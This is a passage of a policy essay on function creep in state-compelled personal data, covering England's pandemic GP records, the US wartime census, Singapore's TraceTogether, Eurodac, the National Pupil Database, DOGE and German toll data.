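In spring 2020, researchers and officials were sending English GP practices large numbers of requests for data about Covid-19. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, their professional body, wanted somebody else to handle these requests. On 15 April they backed a central collection through a joint committee. NHS England's *GPES data for pandemic planning and research* describes this collection as a "tactical solution". NHS Digital then required every practice to supply coded records with patients' names, addresses and NHS numbers.

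NHS Digital promised several times that the extraction would be a narrow exception. Its *Explanatory note* described the extraction as temporary and said it would end with the emergency, then expected to end on 30 September 2020 unless officials extended it. In *Why are we centralising GP data to support research during the pandemic?*, Short, the agency's clinical lead, wrote that it would use and share the data only for coronavirus purposes. Patients could read the same assurance on their practice's website. A surviving copy of the standard notice, *General Practice Transparency Notice for GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research* (2023), limits sharing to "coronavirus response purposes only".

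Two doctors' organisations, the BMA and the RCGP, also gained a role in enforcing the promise. Under NHS Digital's *GPES data for pandemic planning and research (COVID-19)* (2020), they were to review every application for the data, and a GP would sit on the independent panel that considered it. This was a form of collective authorisation, though it rested on an agreed process and covered only requests for pandemic purposes.

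The collection outlasted the emergency, and researchers used the dataset to train Foresight. In February 2026 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, added a second purpose by issuing a direction under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England, which had absorbed NHS Digital, must now share volunteers' records with the approved studies they joined, for any kind of health research. NHS England says in *GP data for Consented Research Service* that this is not a new collection "but it is a new purpose". Gray (2026) told the NHS England board in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* that three organisations were seeking approval: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England.

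The limit failed by the measure used for the other cases. A minister wanted a use that the original promise excluded, and nobody stopped him. His decision is hard to describe as function creep, because he published it. But he didn't need a vote in Parliament, a doctor's agreement or a response from patients in general.

### What the volunteers agreed to

The government's case starts with the half a million volunteers who asked UK Biobank to use their health records. For years the charity couldn't get most of the English GP data because each practice had to check each person's consent. Some diagnoses appear only in GP records. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive and himself a volunteer, wrote that scientists would finally see when an illness began, not only when it put somebody in hospital. The charity would receive codes but no written notes. UK Biobank tells participants that when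 they joined, they agreed to let it use all their health-related records, so they don't need to do anything new.

NHS England also checked the consents by auditing all three studies in 2025, and found their procedures satisfactory. According to Gray, a group that included the National Data Guardian and representatives of the BMA and the RCGP reviewed the results and was satisfied. Outside researchers may use the data only in a secure data environment. Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that works on public trust in health data, supported the change in comments published by the Science Media Centre, arguing that it affected nobody outside the studies.

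medConfidential sees a broken promise to everybody. In medConfidential's *Process note on the GPES Data for Consented Research Direction* (2026), it argues that no promise like the one of 2020 can be trusted in the next emergency, and that politicians can now use the records however they decide. It also objects that "every patient record is being taken", whether or not the patient volunteered for anything.

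Parts of this are too strong. The direction allows sharing only where a participant has given explicit consent, or where mental capacity law permits research on someone who can't consent. A minister who wanted to give the whole dataset to an AI company would need another direction or some other power. medConfidential says that officials are already discussing a direction for "unconsented cohorts", but it offers no document to support this. medConfidential has a better point about collection. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* requires practices to supply data on all registered patients except Type 1 objectors for the new purpose, although NHS England will pass on only the volunteers' records.

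The group was also right to worry about what patients would read. Officials told practices that the new legal notice required no action. A practice that took this literally would have left the pandemic-only promise on its website after it stopped being true. By May, NHS England was telling practices in its guidance to make sure their privacy notices were up to date.

A promise about a patient's record is owed mainly to that patient, who can release the custodian from it by consenting to the transfer. If a volunteer wants UK Biobank to have her GP record, it would be odd to refuse because of a promise meant to protect her. Her consent also passes the test for freedom quite well, because although she needed a doctor and so had little choice about the record, she could ignore UK Biobank's invitation and still see the doctor.

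UK Biobank's volunteers gave their consent when they joined between 2006 and 2010, before the NHS told them in 2020 that this particular copy of their GP records was for the pandemic. A volunteer could reasonably have believed both that UK Biobank might ask her GP for her record and that it would not get the pandemic copy. In Pulse's *GP patient data to be made available for research*, David Wrigley of the BMA accepted that the direction to share this data covered only people who had explicitly consented. But he pointed out that the consent process was twenty years old, and asked for the NHS app to show patients when their data was due to move. This seems a modest request. A new message with an easy way to refuse would have brought their consent up to date.

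The new route also removes the GP as a check. UK Biobank had argued that seeking agreement practice by practice could never work. In *Annex 4B* (2026), medConfidential disputes this, noting that practices had given such agreement to OpenSAFELY, a system that lets researchers analyse GP records without removing them. It adds that UK Biobank obtained coded records on about 230,000 participants in the 2010s through the companies that supply GPs' software, and asks on what legal basis. Those participants had agreed in writing to the linking of their records, but their consent doesn't establish that the software companies had the authority to release the records.

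In April 2026 somebody offered UK Biobank data for sale on a website of the Chinese company Alibaba, which tested how informed volunteers' consent had been. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records a minister telling MPs that three accredited Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately and that it was not yet clear how it had reached the website. UK Biobank paused all access, and its oversight committee called the offer a serious breach of contract. The GP data is meant to stay on UK Biobank's own platform, which should make a repeat harder. Volunteers may withdraw, but that doesn't recover data already downloaded. The dataset is now reopening in stages, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for researchers who use it.

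NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* gives a legal obligation as the ground for collecting the records and a public task as the ground for sharing them, so NHS England itself doesn't rely on consent under data protection law. Consent instead satisfies the duty of confidentiality and is a condition of the minister's direction. This is consistent with the GDPR, under which consent given to public bodies is doubtful, but it makes the volunteers' protection depend partly on the minister, who could set a different condition in a later direction.

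### The cost of missing records

Researchers have a serious objection to both consent and opt-outs. People who refuse may differ from those who don't, so a study or a model that lacks their records may be wrong about them. The size of the error in a simple count is easy to work out:

true rate − measured rate = share missing × (rate among the missing − rate among the rest)

Suppose 4 per cent of the patients who stay in a dataset have diabetes, against 8 per cent of those who opt out. If 5.5 per cent of patients opt out, the true rate is 4.22 per cent and a study of the remaining records would show 4 per cent, a difference that would rarely matter. If 30 per cent of a small minority community opts out, the true rate there is 5.2 per cent, and a health service that plans for 4 per cent will provide too few clinics. A model trained on the same records could also underestimate the risk for the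 people who most distrust the system, because others with the same background opted out.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the worry that opt-outs bias research data. In a 2009 BMJ review of 17 studies, Kho and colleagues found that patients who allowed researchers to use their records differed from those who refused, but in no consistent direction, so researchers can't correct for refusals with a standard adjustment. The argument is strongest for datasets meant to cover everybody. It is harder to make for UK Biobank, because about 94 per cent of the people it invited never joined, and its volunteers are healthier and better off than the population. GP records will fill gaps in what researchers know about the volunteers, but they won't add anyone who declined to take part.

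Overriding refusals wouldn't reliably correct the count, because patients who lose trust also tell their doctors less. If 30 per cent of a community opts out, it has probably lost trust, and a custodian would do better to find out why.

### Whether an opt-out binds the custodian

Opt-outs helped to stop two national data collections in England, which is more than most legal complaints about health data have achieved. They worked mainly through political pressure. Each objection made the dataset less valuable and showed ministers that a voter was angry, and a million objections in a month made the plan hard to defend. Ministers chose to stop, but no law required them to, however many people opted out.

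The custodian sometimes didn't apply opt-outs it found inconvenient. After care.data, the information centre failed for about two years to honour some 700,000 objections to data sharing. It explained that the objections, as worded, could also have stopped patients receiving invitations to cancer screening. In 2016, the privacy regulator had to obtain a formal undertaking from the centre to correct this. During the pandemic, the NHS said from the start that the national opt-out would not generally apply to data uses that supported the response.

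The Type 1 objection has been the most effective opt-out, because it works before the record leaves the practice. It is so strict that a UK Biobank volunteer who once registered one and forgot about it will be left out of the new service despite her explicit consent. Yet it still depends on goodwill, because practices have a legal duty to supply the data. In its *General Practice Transparency Notice*, NHS England explains that it respects Type 1 objections because it agreed to do so with the National Data Guardian, the BMA and the RCGP.

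The health secretary may soon take over that agreement. The Health Bill, which ministers published in May 2026, would transfer NHS England's data functions to the health secretary, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet. The bill would also compel GPs to share records with a planned single patient record, as Pulse's *GP leaders warn Health Bill gives ministers sweeping powers over patient data* reports. Booth and Smith (2026), in *medConfidential Bulletin, 22nd May 2026*, warn that an opt-out may one day do less than it does now, or that patients may have to register it again. They are campaigners and are predicting the worst. Parliament could prevent that outcome by writing the Type 1 objection into the bill, so that ministers could not ignore it without changing the law.

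## Function creep, and cases in which the limits gave way

The health secretary broke a promise when he gave the pandemic GP records a second purpose, but he published his decision. Function creep is harder to detect because nobody announces a decision, and sometimes it is unclear whether anyone made one. Critics apply the term to almost any new use of data, so judging cases requires a narrower definition.

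### Koops's definition

In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) writes that scholars had used the term for years without analysing it. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does.

A data-processing system can be a card index, a phone app with its server, or a freezer of blood samples with a register. Its proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it could do. A blood sample can always identify the person it came from, but identifying people isn't part of the proper activity of a laboratory that keeps samples to diagnose disease.

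A change is transformative if it alters the kind of thing the system does. Testing for 25 diseases instead of one is more of the same job for the laboratory, but identifying murder suspects is a different job, and a parent who was happy with the screening might well object to it.

The change is imperceptible when people don't recognise it as a change in kind while it is happening. Ten small extensions can add up to a different system without anybody having considered the total, even when each is announced. The abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, where Koops presented the paper, distinguishes function creep from innovation on the ground that the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative".

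"Therewith" means that the last element follows from the others. The change is open to challenge because it happened unnoticed, without the debate that a change of that size called for. The label is pejorative, and Koops notes that "creep" suggests stealth and uncanniness. But on this definition, calling something function creep only means that a debate is overdue, and the new use may turn out to be justified once people have had it.

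The definition leaves open who must fail to notice the change. Officials who sign a data-sharing agreement know about the change, but the people in the records may not. For compelled data, the most sensible test is whether the public or its legislature could see the change, since the state made its promise to them.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects that definitions like this one treat repurposing as an exception, when developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. The essay's main example is the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid and announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company. The programme said Palantir had no access to personal data, but the possibility that the data could be used in another way still put people in danger, and Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from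 the Assad government.

Kornweitz is right that custodians should expect requests for new uses and plan for them. But if all repurposing is function creep, the term no longer distinguishes changes that people debated from those they didn't, and Koops's definition doesn't require creep to be rare. The two may also be closer on remedies than the criticism implies. Koops wants custodians to reassess regularly what a system does and, if it has changed, to justify or curb the change.

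### Breaches, new laws and research

Function creep usually involves people with authorised access to the data, whereas a data breach is a failure of security. When somebody offered UK Biobank's data for sale in April 2026, it was a breach rather than function creep, because the charity's purposes had not changed and nobody in authority had approved the sale.

An openly debated change of law can break a promise as badly as function creep does, but voters can see it and respond. Ordinary research reuse usually differs from function creep because it isn't transformative. For example, a hospital that counts how many of its patients developed complications is still using their records to understand illness.

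### Sweden's newborn blood register

Since 1975 Swedish hospitals have taken blood from almost every newborn to test for phenylketonuria (PKU) and other rare diseases, and have kept the dried samples. A biobank law that took effect in 2003 allowed the samples to be used only for purposes such as diagnosis, research and checking the quality of care, which did not include solving crimes.

In September 2003 a man stabbed Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, in a Stockholm department store, and she died the next day. Police had a suspect, Mijailo Mijailović, and DNA from the crime. According to the Library of Congress's *The Use of DNA from Genealogy Sites to Solve Crimes in Sweden* (2020), they obtained his newborn sample from a biobank, and it matched. Parliament had never specified whether police search powers covered the biobank.

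The Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 500 Swedes in December 2004. Often several generations of a family were missing, so nobody was left to give DNA for comparison. Parliament temporarily changed the law so that, from 8 February 2005 to 30 June 2006, the police board and the forensic medicine board could request newborn samples to identify people killed in mass disasters. The forensic team used 124 of these samples. By September 2005 DNA had helped identify 45 Swedes, and 31 of those identifications relied on these samples (Holmlund, Lodestad and colleagues, 2006, *Experiences from DNA analysis in Sweden for the identification of tsunami victims*).

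The tsunami law transformed a medical register into a means of identifying the dead, but the change was conspicuous, so it wasn't function creep. The Lindh case is harder to classify. The new use was different in kind and no legislature had approved it, so the limit gave way. Yet using one sample in one murder inquiry doesn't clearly change the purpose of a register of millions. The inquiry could have been the start of function creep, but the Library of Congress reported in 2020 that police hadn't used the register since.

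A later court ruling made a repeat less likely. Prosecutors in an assault case wanted two stored samples from a person whom the suspect had allegedly infected with a chronic virus, and the victim agreed. Sweden's Supreme Court, Högsta domstolen (2018), still refused because people would stop trusting biobanks if police could use them, and it held that the biobank rules would normally block a seizure. The samples were in a different Stockholm biobank from the newborn register, although the Library of Congress describes the case as being about the register. The court expressly left open a question about how far the register's own rules bar seizure.

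The emergency exception for the tsunami became permanent eighteen years later, though through an open vote and for a use that few families would oppose. The *Biobank Act (2023:38)* (2023), in Biobank Sweden's unofficial translation, lets the police or the forensic board demand a newborn sample to identify any dead person if there are special reasons. It covers samples that hospitals took before the Act existed. The health authority, Socialstyrelsen, confirms in *Information om användning av biobanksprover för identifiering av avlidna* (2023) that relatives needn't consent. The Act also imposes fines for using the samples for purposes it doesn't permit.

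### The American census in wartime

The 1929 census law allowed the Census Bureau to use the answers people were required to give only for statistics, and allowed only its sworn employees to see individual forms. It also barred any use of the information "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates".

The FBI and military intelligence agencies wanted access to individual census records before the United States entered the war. In late 1939, after the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused the FBI's requests, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies drafted an amendment to open the records. The census director, William Austin, opposed it, and the government dropped the idea early in 1940 because it might discourage people from answering that year's census. According to Anderson and Seltzer in *Discussion*, the government forced Austin to retire in 1941,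 and within days of taking over, his successor, J.C. Capt, began leading an effort to remove the bureau's own confidentiality rule. A bill stalled in the House, and an attempt to get an executive order failed after Pearl Harbor. Capt then arranged for an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942.

The bureau began helping the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast before the Act passed. It supplied tables from the 1940 census showing how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in each city block or small district. On 21 March, Capt told the bureau's statistician on the project, Calvert Dedrick, not to let "old Bureau habits" hamper him. The tables contained no names, so officials could treat them as ordinary statistics, but it is doubtful that supplying them complied with the ban on using answers to people's detriment. The government later imprisoned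 about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, in camps.

A table of counts can help searchers locate people even if it contains no names. Suppose a city has 50,000 homes on 1,000 equal blocks, and 300 families from a targeted group live on just 40 of those blocks. Without the table, a soldier who knocks on a random door has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding one of the families. With it, he can search only the 2,000 homes on those 40 blocks, and his chance rises 25-fold to 15 per cent. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data". They fall between national totals, which are too coarse to target anyone, and individual records.

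The bureau also released names. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied them in seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The list had 79 names. The Secret Service was investigating threats to President Roosevelt, and one man had said that "we ought to have enough guts to kill Roosevelt", as Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* reports. He had said it 17 months earlier and was already in hospital with schizophrenia. The threat was a good reason to investigate him, but it doesn't explain why the Secret Service needed 79 people's addresses when the authorities already knew where he was.

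The speed of the reply led Seltzer to suspect that such requests were routine. The researchers also found references to five later requests about other people. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, says the bureau gave information on individuals to the FBI and on businesses to war planning agencies. The releases broke no law. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947, and the bureau denied for decades that it had ever given out names. It apologised in 2000 for the neighbourhood tables. Anderson and Seltzer documented the 1943 list only in 2007. The Census Bureau had no record of it, so they searched the files of the chief clerk at its parent department, Commerce.

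The names don't fit Koops's definition neatly, because Congress had openly suspended the rule and newspapers had reported why. The block tables fit better, because they looked like the counts of people by area that the bureau had always published, but soldiers were using them to decide where to search. Hermann Habermann, a former deputy director of the bureau, has defended its conduct as serving the common good as the government understood it in 1942. Anderson and Seltzer reply that people inside the government disputed the policy at the time. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, thought nobody had made the case for mass removal on security grounds.

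The bureau produced similar tables sixty years later. In 2002 and 2003 it gave customs and Homeland Security officials counts of people of Arab ancestry, first for cities and then by postal code and detailed ancestry. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". The bureau answered that the figures were already public. That is a fair point about secrecy, but anyone can still use a public table to target a neighbourhood. Nobody has shown that officials used these tables to find individuals. After protests in 2004, the bureau began requiring senior staff to review such requests.

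### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Officials can also break a promise without changing any law, if the promise never had legal force. Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a token for people without smartphones, used Bluetooth to record which users had been near each other, so that health officials could warn an infected person's contacts. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, assured the public that the data was only for contact tracing. By the end of the year, nearly 80 per cent of residents had adopted TraceTogether, partly because the government planned to require the app or token for entry to many public places.

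On 4 January 2021 another minister told Parliament that police could already demand the data for criminal investigations. The power came from the Criminal Procedure Code, which let police order anyone to produce information relevant to a case. Balakrishnan then disclosed that police had used this power to seek TraceTogether data in a murder inquiry. He said he hadn't had the Code in mind when he gave his assurance.

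Until that answer in Parliament, this was close to a textbook case of function creep. A health tool had become a potential source of evidence about who people associated with, and users had no reason to suspect it. The government could have written an exemption before asking people to carry the device, though an official could reasonably say that police should use any lawful means to solve a murder and that exempting one database from a general power would have been odd.

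The government admitted its error and passed a law in February 2021 that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law gave people more protection than they had a month earlier, but it also confirmed a use that the original promise had excluded. Citizens who had joined because of that promise could see that it had depended on a minister's knowledge of criminal procedure.

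### Eurodac's move into policing

The European Union changed the law before giving police access to Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. The database opened in January 2003 to settle which country should handle an asylum claim. If someone who had applied in Greece applied again in Germany, a match would show it. Applicants aged 14 or over had to give their prints, and the system kept them for up to ten years.

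Interior ministers asked for police access to Eurodac in 2007. The European Commission proposed it in 2009, dropped it the next year and tried again in 2012. The new law passed in 2013, and from July 2015 national police forces and the EU's police agency, Europol, could search its fingerprints in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. They first had to check other databases and show reasonable grounds to think the search would help.

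The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, said the Commission hadn't shown that police needed to search asylum seekers' fingerprints in Eurodac. It also objected to the effect on asylum seekers as a group. If detectives find an unknown fingerprint on a door after a robbery, they can use Eurodac to identify an asylum seeker who touched it, whether or not he was involved. They may have no file to search if the print belongs to a citizen with no criminal record. The asylum seeker is therefore more likely to be investigated for touching the same door, because he once needed protection.

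A further law, which has applied since June 2026, lowers the minimum age to six, adds facial images and identity details, makes Eurodac a general tool for managing migration, and makes police searches easier. Sweden has opened its own records in a similar way. The government's *Prop. 2024/25:37* proposed letting police, from July 2025, compare the faces and fingerprints of suspects in certain serious cases with the Migration Agency's register.

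Each step was public and approved by elected legislators, so no single one qualifies as function creep. The case is stronger for the whole sequence, which turned a system for allocating asylum claims into one that also supports policing and migration control, while legislators considered only the next extension at each vote. Police have a real interest in identifying an attacker who left fingerprints, and the conditions of 2013 were more than a formality. But open debate gave asylum seekers little protection, because it protects people mainly through their votes and asylum seekers could not vote.

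### England's pupils and the Home Office

Several times a year, schools in England must send the Department for Education their pupils' details, including names, home addresses and ethnicity. The department keeps them in the National Pupil Database, which holds records on more than 20 million people. When the government began collecting names in the early 2000s, it told Parliament that it had no interest in individual pupils' identities and would use the data only for statistics. Over the next decade it opened the database to outside researchers and companies.

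In 2015 the department agreed to help the Home Office trace families that immigration officials had lost contact with and suspected of being in the country illegally. They could request the addresses and schools of up to 1,500 children a month. Neither department announced the agreement, and Parliament didn't vote on it. Campaigners and journalists got the details through freedom of information requests in 2016.

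By then schools had begun asking for each child's nationality and country of birth. Ministers said the Home Office wouldn't receive the answers, but the original agreement had provided for sharing nationality data once schools had collected it. Officials removed that clause only in October 2016, after a campaign had urged parents to refuse the question. The department stopped collecting nationality in 2018 but went on sharing addresses. A compulsory audit by the privacy regulator, which reported in 2020, found widespread failings in the department's data handling and made 139 recommendations.

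This case meets every part of Koops's definition. A database for statistics became a way to find particular families, and the people in it couldn't have known. In the government's defence, enforcing immigration law is a legitimate task, and an address can also help police find a child in danger. That would have been a good argument to put to Parliament, where MPs might have asked how many parents would keep a child away from school to avoid being found. Missing school would harm children who had no say in where they lived. In 2025, the American tax authority made a comparable address-sharing agreement with immigration enforcement, but the agreement was soon challenged in court.

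### DOGE and federal records

In the 2025 American cases, officials gave staff access to records before anyone had settled whether those staff were entitled to it. The Social Security Administration holds earnings histories, bank details and, for disability claims, medical evidence. It adopted a confidentiality rule in 1937, soon after it began collecting records. In February 2025 its acting head, Michelle King, left after a dispute over giving DOGE staff access to the agency's records. The White House replaced her with Leland Dudek, an agency employee who had been helping DOGE.

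The government said the team needed the records to find fraud and waste. This concern had some basis, since the agency's inspector general had estimated nearly $72 billion in improper payments over eight years, though that was under 1 per cent of the benefits paid. The government could also cite the Privacy Act's exception for employees who need records for their work. In March 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland temporarily blocked the team's access, and in April she issued a longer-lasting order. She found that the government hadn't explained why the team needed identifiable records on millions of people when anonymised data might have been enough at first. In June, the Supreme Court restored the team's access while the case continued, with three justices dissenting.

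In January 2026 the government had to correct what it had told the court. It disclosed that team members had used an outside server without approval to share data, and that one had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to check voter rolls. Hollander then ordered discovery, in which the parties must produce evidence, into allegations that DOGE had ignored her orders. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that she has refused to withdraw that order. She has not yet ruled on the allegations.

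On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the files of federal employees, had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing millions of records to DOGE agents. Cote will decide the remedy later, notes Trujillo (2026) in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group on the winning side. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, reported for Fortune that Cote said the government's lawyers "barely defend" the access.

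The ruling came some twenty months after DOGE's staff first gained access. The plaintiffs still want the court to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE agents hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The government argues that no further relief is needed, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). A deletion order works only if somebody knows where all the copies are, and the government's correction in the Social Security case suggests that the government may not know.

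Access to personnel files can be function creep even if every user had government credentials. Agencies keep those files to manage their employees, but DOGE's staff wanted them for a government-wide overhaul with no defined scope. Journalists and unions noticed the change within weeks, and officials seem to have relied more on speed than on stealth. The staff had already seen the records by the time a court could examine the legal basis for their access.

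### What the failures have in common

These cases show what made it easy for limits to give way, but not how often they do, since all of them are failures or near-failures. Most obviously, reuse took the requester very little effort. The army would have had to canvass whole cities to find Japanese Americans without the census, and the Home Office would have had to trace each family through landlords and employers. Once another body has compelled people to answer, the requester needs only a copy, and requests that would never have justified a new collection begin to look worthwhile. The German test of whether the state could have collected the data afresh is meant to address this problem.

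New uses also tend to start with a case that is hard to oppose, such as a murdered minister or a threat to the president. Anyone who objects seems to be siding with the criminal. But once officials get access for one case, they have shown that it is possible, and the next request can be for something less serious. Predictions that a power will stay narrow therefore deserve some scepticism. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) quotes a Swedish committee that found it "hardly thinkable" to extend the surveillance powers of the terrorism law to serious crime in general. But since October 2023 Swedish police have been able to use covert surveillance to prevent serious crime by criminal networks, without suspecting a particular person of a particular offence. In the Lindh case, by contrast, police got their sample and the practice went no further.

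The pupil agreement stayed secret for about a year and the 1943 list for more than sixty years, and people can't contest a transfer they haven't heard of. But Eurodac changed publicly, so publicity alone doesn't keep a limit in place.

The custodian's position seems to have mattered more. The Census Bureau refused the FBI under Austin and volunteered its help under Capt, with the same statute in force. The Social Security Administration changed course similarly when Dudek replaced King. In England, both departments answered to the same cabinet, so an education secretary who refused the Home Office would have been defying colleagues. A custodian whose superiors want the data can refuse only as long as they allow it. The Stockholm biobank that refused prosecutors in 2018 was in a stronger position because it could still go to the Supreme Court after losing in the appeal court, and it kept the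 samples.

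## Cases in which the limits held, and what held them

Custodians other than the Stockholm biobank have also withstood pressure from police, ministers and intelligence agencies, some for decades. Their protections ranged from a single sentence in a statute to a phone app that never created the record officials wanted.

### German motorway tolls

Germany has charged lorries for using its motorways since January 2005. The system records each lorry's number plate, route and times of travel, and roadside checks can add a photograph of the vehicle and the driver's name. Hauliers can't lawfully avoid this data collection, and the records could help detectives trace a stolen cargo or place a suspect near a crime.

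Germany's original toll law of 2002 allowed officials to use the data only for charging and enforcing the toll. That restriction was first tested in August 2003, before the system had charged anyone, when a local court in Gummersbach read it narrowly in the light of general police powers and ordered the seizure of toll data about a stolen container lorry. According to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a legal opinion from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the federal data protection commissioner then suggested a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence prohibiting any "transfer, use or seizure" of the data under other legislation.

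The old clause stated what the data was for but left judges to decide how that fitted with the code of criminal procedure, a conflict the new sentence settled in advance. When a driver used his lorry to kill someone in 2005, prosecutors could not use the toll records. The interior minister announced a bill to lift the restriction, according to Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*. The civil liberties group objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the data stayed within it. The murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl prompted similar calls to lift the restriction, according to the group's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*.

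The research service wrote in its opinion that the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only possible way to solve a murder, because the state also has a duty to prosecute crime. But it found no sign that this was true of the lorry killing. It also suggested that parliament consider replacing the absolute ban with the ordinary data protection rules, which allow transfers for prosecuting crime, but parliament did not do so.

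In a later case, the ban probably delayed an arrest. From 2008 a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways and seriously injured a woman. Police couldn't search the toll records for lorries that had passed the scenes, so they set up their own number-plate readers on the affected routes and caught him in 2013. The ban also meant that police had to justify collecting new data on particular roads for one investigation, instead of searching a record of every lorry in the country. During that year's coalition talks, Hans-Peter Friedrich, then interior minister, wanted access to toll data, but the idea was dropped.

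More recently, the haulage industry has pressed for toll data to be used to enforce EU restrictions on cabotage, which is domestic haulage by foreign firms. Toll records could show who breaks the rules. In 2021 Ulrich Kelber, then the data protection commissioner, objected to a plan to use them for this, arguing that it had nothing to do with the original purpose (*Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Kabotage’* (2021)). BGL's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026), an industry association's entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, calls for opening toll data to cabotage checks, which suggests that inspectors still lack access.

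The limit has held against the police since 2004, but the amount of data has grown and the records are becoming more detailed. A 2021 government bill in the Bundestag provided for using toll records as evidence in proceedings over unpaid tolls and for statistics. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) proposed a smartphone option for paying the toll and would let inspectors collect up to ten hours of status data from those phones. It left the exclusive-use clause unchanged and gave police no access. The amendment appeared in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), on 1 December.

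### The census that Germany's judges stopped

The toll clause was so strict partly because of an earlier case about a census. West Germany planned to count its population on 27 April 1983, and every household had to answer. The Census Act also allowed officials to use the answers for administration. Local authorities could use them to correct their population registers. Statistical offices could pass on individual answers, without names, to ministries that needed them for their work and to municipalities for planning.

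More than a thousand people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court normally expects complainants to wait until an official applies a law to them, but it accepted these complaints early because the census would otherwise be over before the court could rule. It suspended the census two weeks before the count, when no one had yet filled in a form.

In its judgment that December, the Court accepted a compulsory census for statistics and accepted that the state can't specify every use of statistics in advance, since their value lies in serving many purposes. But that freedom made it more important to keep the answers away from officials who make decisions about individuals. The Court struck down the comparison with population registers because it mixed statistics with administration in a way people couldn't understand or foresee. The Act barred officials from using what they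 learned from the comparison against anyone, but once they had used an answer to correct a register, other authorities would rely on the entry without knowing where it came from.

The Court also struck down the transfers to ministries and municipalities. Town hall staff could recognise a household from its other answers, so removing names offered little protection there. The Court left in place a provision for sharing data with researchers, so it did not object to reuse itself.

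Parliament rewrote the law, and the census went ahead in 1987 with a stricter separation between statistics and administration. The delay left planners with outdated figures for four years, and many people still boycotted the count. The judgment set a rule for later collections. According to the research service's opinion on toll data, when the state compels people to provide personal data, the legislature must define the purpose precisely and for the specific field. The state can't store identifiable data for purposes it hasn't yet decided.

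### American census answers since 1947

American census secrecy rests on a statute that Congress has strengthened several times since the wartime disclosures. Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code still restricts census answers to statistical use and to the Census Bureau's sworn staff, as the 1929 law did. An employee who wrongly discloses an answer faces up to five years in prison.

The rule had a gap like the one in Germany's first toll law. The Federal Trade Commission demanded that a paper company hand over its own copies of reports it had given the Census Bureau. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1961 because the statute protected only what the bureau held. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the next year.

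In 1980, FBI agents arrived with a search warrant at a census office in Colorado Springs, where they suspected staff of falsifying forms. Census Bureau officials kept them from taking the questionnaires. Two years later, two local governments asked the Supreme Court for access to census address lists so they could challenge their population counts. Federal funding depended on the figures, and the governments weren't trying to locate anyone. The Court unanimously refused, holding that the secrecy rule had no exception for good reasons.

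In 2010 the Justice Department similarly advised that census secrecy was not overridden by the powers to demand records in the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law passed after the attacks of September 2001. That advice binds the executive only until the department reverses it. In 2018, when a member of Congress asked whether the department still agreed with the advice, officials privately decided to say little in case the issue came up again.

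As of 2026 the rule appears to be holding, since no transfer of individual answers to police or immigration officers has come to light. That isn't proof, given how long the wartime list stayed hidden. Keeping forms secret also doesn't prevent harm from published tables. Adding statistical noise to those tables makes people harder to trace, but a 2026 ban on the practice weakens that protection. Individual census records stay secret for only 72 years, after which the government opens them to the public.

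### Contact tracing without a central record

Legislators can later remove the protection that a statute gives a record. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries avoided this risk by building contact-tracing apps that never created a central record of who had met whom.

Germany's Corona-Warn-App, launched in June 2020, used a system that Apple and Google built into iPhones and Android phones. Each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to produce short codes, which it broadcast over Bluetooth and changed several times an hour. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for about two weeks. A user who tested positive could choose to upload the daily keys from the infectious period, but not the codes received from others. Every other phone then downloaded those keys, recreated the codes from them, compared these with the codes in its own memory and displayed a warning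 if any matched.

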